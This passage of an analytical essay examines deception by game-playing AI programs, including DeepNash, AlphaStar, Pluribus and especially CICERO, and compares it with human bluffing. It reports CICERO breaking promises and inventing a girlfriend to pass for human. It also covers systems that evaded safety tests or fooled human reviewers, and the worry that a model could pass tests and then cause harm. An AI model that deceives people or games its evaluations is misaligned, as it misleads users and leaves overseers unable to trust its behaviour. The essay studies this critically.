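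*The Moral Poker Face* (McBain, 2003) argues that everyday life lacks this shared expectation. It responds to László Mérő, who had used game theory and Kantian ethics to defend bluffing in everyday situations. Poker players know that bluffing is part of the game, but someone who asks a neighbour whether a used car runs well has not joined a game. The paper adds that even if people knew that others might bluff, their strategies would not necessarily reach an equilibrium. In Kuhn poker, Anna has no reason to bluff more than the right amount against an equilibrium opponent, but without an equilibrium there may be no similar limit on bluffing.

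Shared expectations may not be enough to justify deception when outsiders depend on the result. In financial markets, spoofing means placing orders with no intention of trading, so that demand looks higher than it is. Hersch (2020), in *You Can Bluff but You Should Not Spoof*, rejects the comparison with poker because speculative trading plays an important economic role and poker does not. Spoofing also differs from bluffing because a spoofer tries to cancel the order before anyone accepts it, whereas Anna has to pay if Ben calls her bluff.

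### Hidden pieces and distant armies

Programs have learned to bluff in other games whose rules allow it. In Stratego, players can see where their opponent's pieces stand but not what they are until two pieces meet. The strongest piece is the 10. The Spy, the weakest piece that can move, captures the 10 if it attacks first.

*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) describes a match in which DeepMind's program DeepNash chased an opponent's 8 with an unrevealed Scout, which ranks 2. The opponent led the Scout toward their Spy, attacked with the Spy and lost it. This is clearer evidence of a false belief than Linus Loeliger's fold to Pluribus, because a poker player may fold out of doubt, but attacking with the Spy makes little sense unless the other piece is probably the 10. In another match, an opponent attacked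 DeepNash's unrevealed 10 with an 8, apparently taking the 10 for a weaker piece.

DeepNash also gave up material to keep its pieces hidden. In one position it could have captured a 6 with its 9, but it gave that move no probability, probably because the capture would have revealed the 9. In another, it had lost a 7 and an 8 but still estimated its chance of winning at about 70%, because it had identified many of its opponent's strongest pieces and revealed none of its own.

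Perolat and colleagues trained DeepNash only to approach a Nash equilibrium. They say they use words like "deception" and "bluffing" because a human observer would naturally describe its play that way. DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked matches on an online platform, but a few selected positions don't show how often it bluffed or how much its bluffs contributed to its wins.

The evidence is weaker for AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for StarCraft II, a video game in which players cannot see the whole map. Park and colleagues say that AlphaStar learned to send forces to one area as a distraction while planning to attack elsewhere, citing a news article. AlphaStar learned partly from human games, so it may have copied its feints from them, whereas DeepNash had no human examples. An army that turns back may also reflect a change of plan. To show that it was a feint, a researcher would have to check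 whether AlphaStar would still have sent the army if the opponent could not see it.

### CICERO's promises

In Diplomacy, players can mislead each other with words as well as moves. Seven players compete for control of a map, negotiate in private, and then carry out their written orders simultaneously. Meta explains that no agreement is binding, so players can misrepresent their plans. In 2022, Meta presented CICERO, which Noam Brown also worked on. The program combined a language model with a planner that chose its moves. In 40 online games against 82 people, it scored more than double the humans' average.

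Diplomacy's rules allow lying, but CICERO's developers tried to make it honest. *We need to talk about Cicero*, a critical essay, quotes them as saying they had made it "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". They trained it on human messages selected for truthfulness and based its messages on the moves it currently planned. According to *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI*, they also used a filter meant to remove messages that contradicted those plans. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Meta's new AI can beat human players at Diplomacy* quotes Mike Lewis, one of the developers, as saying that CICERO was "designed to never intentionally backstab" but that "sometimes it changes its mind".

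Honesty was also meant to help CICERO win. In Popular Science's *Meta’s new AI can use deceit to conquer a board game world*, Brown says that experienced players see Diplomacy as a game about trust. The article reports that early versions deceived more and did poorly, and that CICERO improved after researchers added filters. Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie* overstates CICERO's honesty when it says the designers made it "totally honest". Brown acknowledges in Screenshot's *Meta’s new AI can deceive and beat humans at a classic board game* that CICERO would strategically leave out information.

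Park and colleagues studied transcripts of the games and concluded that CICERO was "an expert liar". In one game, CICERO played France and agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised England that it would defend England if anyone invaded the North Sea, and told Germany that they were ready to attack. In another game, CICERO played Austria and attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When Russia's player asked why, CICERO replied that it had expected Russia to attack first.

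These accounts conflict partly because they set different standards. The developers tried to make each message match CICERO's plan at that moment. Park and colleagues also expect CICERO to keep its promises, but its planner could choose a better move later. A change of plan could explain the attack on Russia. It explains the North Sea case less well, because CICERO had discussed the invasion before it made the promise. But the order of the messages doesn't show what CICERO was planning when it wrote to England. If it had dropped the invasion before making the promise and returned to it afterward, the promise would have been sincere. A record of CICERO's planned moves at the time of each message could settle this.

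The examples also don't show how often CICERO misled people. It sent an average of 130 messages per game, or about 5,200 in all, and Park and colleagues quote only a few. It is also unclear whether its messages did much to help it win. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) reports that CICERO was no less able to win after losing some of its ability to communicate. This casts doubt both on Park and colleagues' claim that deception helped CICERO to an overwhelming victory in the North Sea game and on the idea that it won by earning trust.

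One of CICERO's false statements came after a ten-minute outage, when a player asked where it had been and it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. A filter that compares messages with planned moves could not catch this, because the statement had nothing to do with a move.

### Permission, design and false statements

Rules that permit an act do not show that the designers wanted it, and neither fact shows whether anyone made a false statement.

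| Act | Do the rules allow it? | Did the designers want it? | Is there a false statement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pluribus bets ace high | Yes | They expected bluffs | No |
| DeepNash chases an 8 with a Scout | Yes | They wanted equilibrium play | No |
| AlphaStar feints | Yes | They wanted it to win | No |
| CICERO breaks a promise | Yes | No | Only if it never planned to keep the promise |
| CICERO invents a girlfriend | The rules don't mention it | No | Yes |

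Carson argues that people lie only when they vouch for the truth of what they say, and that false statements about one's plans in the board game Risk are therefore not lies. By the same reasoning, CICERO's promises were not lies even if it never planned to keep them. The girlfriend story is harder to excuse because the player was asking about a real absence, not about the game.

The rules matter much more for deciding whether CICERO wronged its opponents, who knew that a Diplomacy player might betray them, than for deciding whether its developers could control it. A developer who tries to build an honest program and gets a misleading one has failed, even if the rules allow bluffing.

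### Is a learned bluff a warning?

Park and colleagues present Pluribus's bluffs as part of a wider pattern in which AI systems learn to deceive. Their argument is most convincing as a claim about training. A system rewarded only for results may learn to mislead others wherever doing so improves those results, even if nobody asked it to.

Park and colleagues collect examples from different settings. A negotiation program that Meta trained in 2017 learned to feign interest in items it didn't need, so that it could later give them up as if making a concession. Simulated organisms evolved to hide their replication rate whenever a safety test measured it. A robot hand trained to win human reviewers' approval learned to hover between the camera and a ball so that it appeared to be holding the ball. Park and colleagues worry that a more capable system could pass its safety tests in a similar way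 and cause harm after its release.

Pluribus can only fold, call, check, bet or raise, and its strategy is useless for anything else. This is a good reason not to fear Pluribus, but it doesn't answer a claim about training. A better reply is that poker provides little evidence for that claim. Kuhn's solution includes bluffs, so a program that never learned to bluff would have learned poker badly. Brown and Sandholm got the behaviour they expected. The simulated organisms and CICERO are more worrying examples because their designers were trying to get something else.

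Rewards can also encourage honesty. If CICERO's more deceptive versions really did worse, it was probably because Diplomacy players need allies. A person and an AI assistant usually have interests in common, but two poker players don't, so poker may be a poor guide to how assistants will behave. But an assistant rewarded for users' approval is in much the same position as the robot hand, because it can gain by looking helpful without being helpful.

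The reply about domains does not work for language models, because the same model can play poker and give advice about health or money. Park and colleagues describe a test in which a burglar asks where to find an expensive item. GPT-4 pointed to the wrong room about 98% of the time. Most people would do the same, so the result shows that GPT-4 could mislead someone, but not that it tended to mislead its users. GPT-4 also invented alibis in *Hoodwinked*, a text game in which a secret killer tries to avoid banishment. It had not been trained on the game, so its success doesn't show how such training would affect its honesty elsewhere.

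Merrill and Srivastava traced false claims in the card game Bluff partly to model components that also mattered in other settings. Training a model to make false claims in one setting might therefore affect its honesty in others, but they didn't test this by training their models on the game.

A direct test would be to train one copy of a model to win at Bluff, where players often have to make false claims, and another to win at an equally competitive game where misleading opponents gives no advantage. Researchers would then measure how often each copy made false statements to users about topics unrelated to the games. The second copy is a control, since competitive training of any kind might change a model's answers. A third copy trained on poker would show whether misleading bets have the same effect as false claims.

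Park and colleagues want regulators to classify all AI systems capable of deception as high risk or unacceptable, including those built for a single purpose. Read literally, their proposal covers Pluribus. Requiring risk assessments and human oversight for a program that can only play poker would do little to make anyone safer, unless its opponents thought it was human.

### Not knowing who is playing

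Herzog (2017), in *The Game You Are in*, distinguishes deceiving people within a game from misleading them about which game they are in. In her main example, two engineers from different companies are negotiating a joint product. One keeps his budget secret while they discuss money. Later, as they work on a technical problem, the other casually asks how much he would want to spend on a solution, and he tells her. She has not lied, but she has used the trust between fellow engineers to get information for the negotiation. Herzog compares this to ushering someone into the wrong room.

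An undisclosed poker bot misleads people in a similar way. Its bluffs are ordinary poker, but its opponents think they are playing a person. They accepted the risk of being bluffed by other people, not by a program that never tires and bluffs at close to the right rate. Online poker sites generally forbid bots, so the operator is usually breaking the rules. An operator with several bots at one table could also give each bot access to the others' cards.

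CICERO's girlfriend story may have had a similar effect, since Park and colleagues suggest it helped CICERO pass for human. They recommend "bot-or-not" laws, which would require companies to make AI systems easy to tell apart from people. In online poker, such a law would give players the information they need to decide whether to play. It would do less to stop operators who already hide their bots from the site.

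Brown and Sandholm withheld Pluribus's code but published pseudocode for its main parts. Withholding the code meant that no ready-made bot was released, but it probably only delayed anyone determined to build one, since the pseudocode explains the method and the blueprint strategy took little computing power to produce.

Sandholm's company Strategy Robot has also licensed technology from his laboratory for defence and intelligence, according to Carnegie Mellon University's 2019 announcement of Pluribus. Pluribus's poker strategy would be no use to an army, but the same kind of algorithm could learn feints in a military simulation that rewarded them. People caught up in a war have not agreed to play a game, but the laws of war still allow decoys and feints. They forbid soldiers to kill or wound an enemy by pretending to surrender, because this would make it dangerous to accept a real surrender.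 A program that learned only from simulated victories would not follow that rule unless its designers built the rule into the simulation.
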